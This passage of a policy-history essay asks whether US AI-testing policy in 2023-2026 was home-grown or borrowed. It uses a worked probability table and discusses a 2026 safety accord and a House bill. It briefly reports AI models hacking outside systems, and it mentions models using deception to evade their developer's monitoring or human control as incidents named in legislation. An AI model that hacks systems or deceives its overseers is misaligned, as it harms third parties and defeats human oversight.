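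On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

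Like the company commitments that Biden obtained in July 2023, the accord is voluntary and involves outside experts. But it may not have been modelled on them. A president who wants quick results without new legislation has few other options, and Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens with criticism of the constraints that Biden placed on developers. Comparing the full texts could help historians of policy judge whether the accord was borrowed, but the government has not published the detailed framework for testing models. An expert quoted in Fortune's *Baffling* (2026) objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

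A simple example shows how these changes affect the value of persistence as evidence. Suppose that two years after foreign support ends, a home-grown policy is still in force 70% of the time and a borrowed one 20% of the time. Now suppose that either a new danger leads any government without the policy to adopt it 80% of the time, or a new leader scraps 80% of the policies that would otherwise have survived.

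| What else changed | In force if home-grown | In force if borrowed | If the policy is in force | If the policy has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 20% | 3.5 to 1 for home-grown | 2.7 to 1 for borrowed |
| A new danger | 94% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for home-grown | 2.7 to 1 for borrowed |
| A hostile new leader | 14% | 4% | 3.5 to 1 for home-grown | 1.1 to 1 for borrowed |

Trump's repeal of Biden's order and his new measures after Mythos provide almost no evidence about whether the 2023 policies were home-grown or borrowed. A leader hostile to a policy would probably repeal it whatever its origins, and nearly every government would adopt one after a new danger.

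The period from January 2025 to April 2026 is more informative, because the US had a president who disliked his predecessor's AI policy and had not yet had to deal with Mythos. Any policy that survived those 15 months had at least some domestic support, including the testing of advanced models.

That is still far from proof that the testing policy was home-grown. A borrowed institute acquires staff, contracts and allies in industry, which make it harder to close. If such support raised the survival rate of borrowed policies from 20% to 50%, a home-grown policy would be only 1.4 times as likely to survive as a borrowed one. Britain also kept its own institute throughout, so the foreign example that may have inspired the American one never disappeared.

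The American government's renewed action in 2026 is better evidence about the earlier neglect of AI than about policy borrowing. The administration that had repealed Biden's order began examining models before release once it saw what one of them could do. This supports the view that governments had lacked a visible warning. However, by 2026 the government also had experienced testers who could explain the warning, which it lacked before 2023.

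*The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, counts both losing control of a model and a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's monitoring as critical safety incidents. Biden's order had already referred to models that could evade human control through deception. The bill's drafters may have taken the idea from the order, from the same experts or from the incidents of that summer, and their early drafts and emails might show which.

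The most useful papers on the institutes would be those American officials wrote in early 2025, when they decided to keep theirs under a new name. If they argued that the country needed its own testers regardless of what its allies did, that would be good evidence of domestic support by then. If they worried about leaving AI testing to Britain, foreign influence had lasted more than a year after the summit. Neither finding would establish why the Biden administration created the institute in 2023. To learn that, a researcher would need papers from the weeks before Sunak's announcement and from the six days between it and Harris's.
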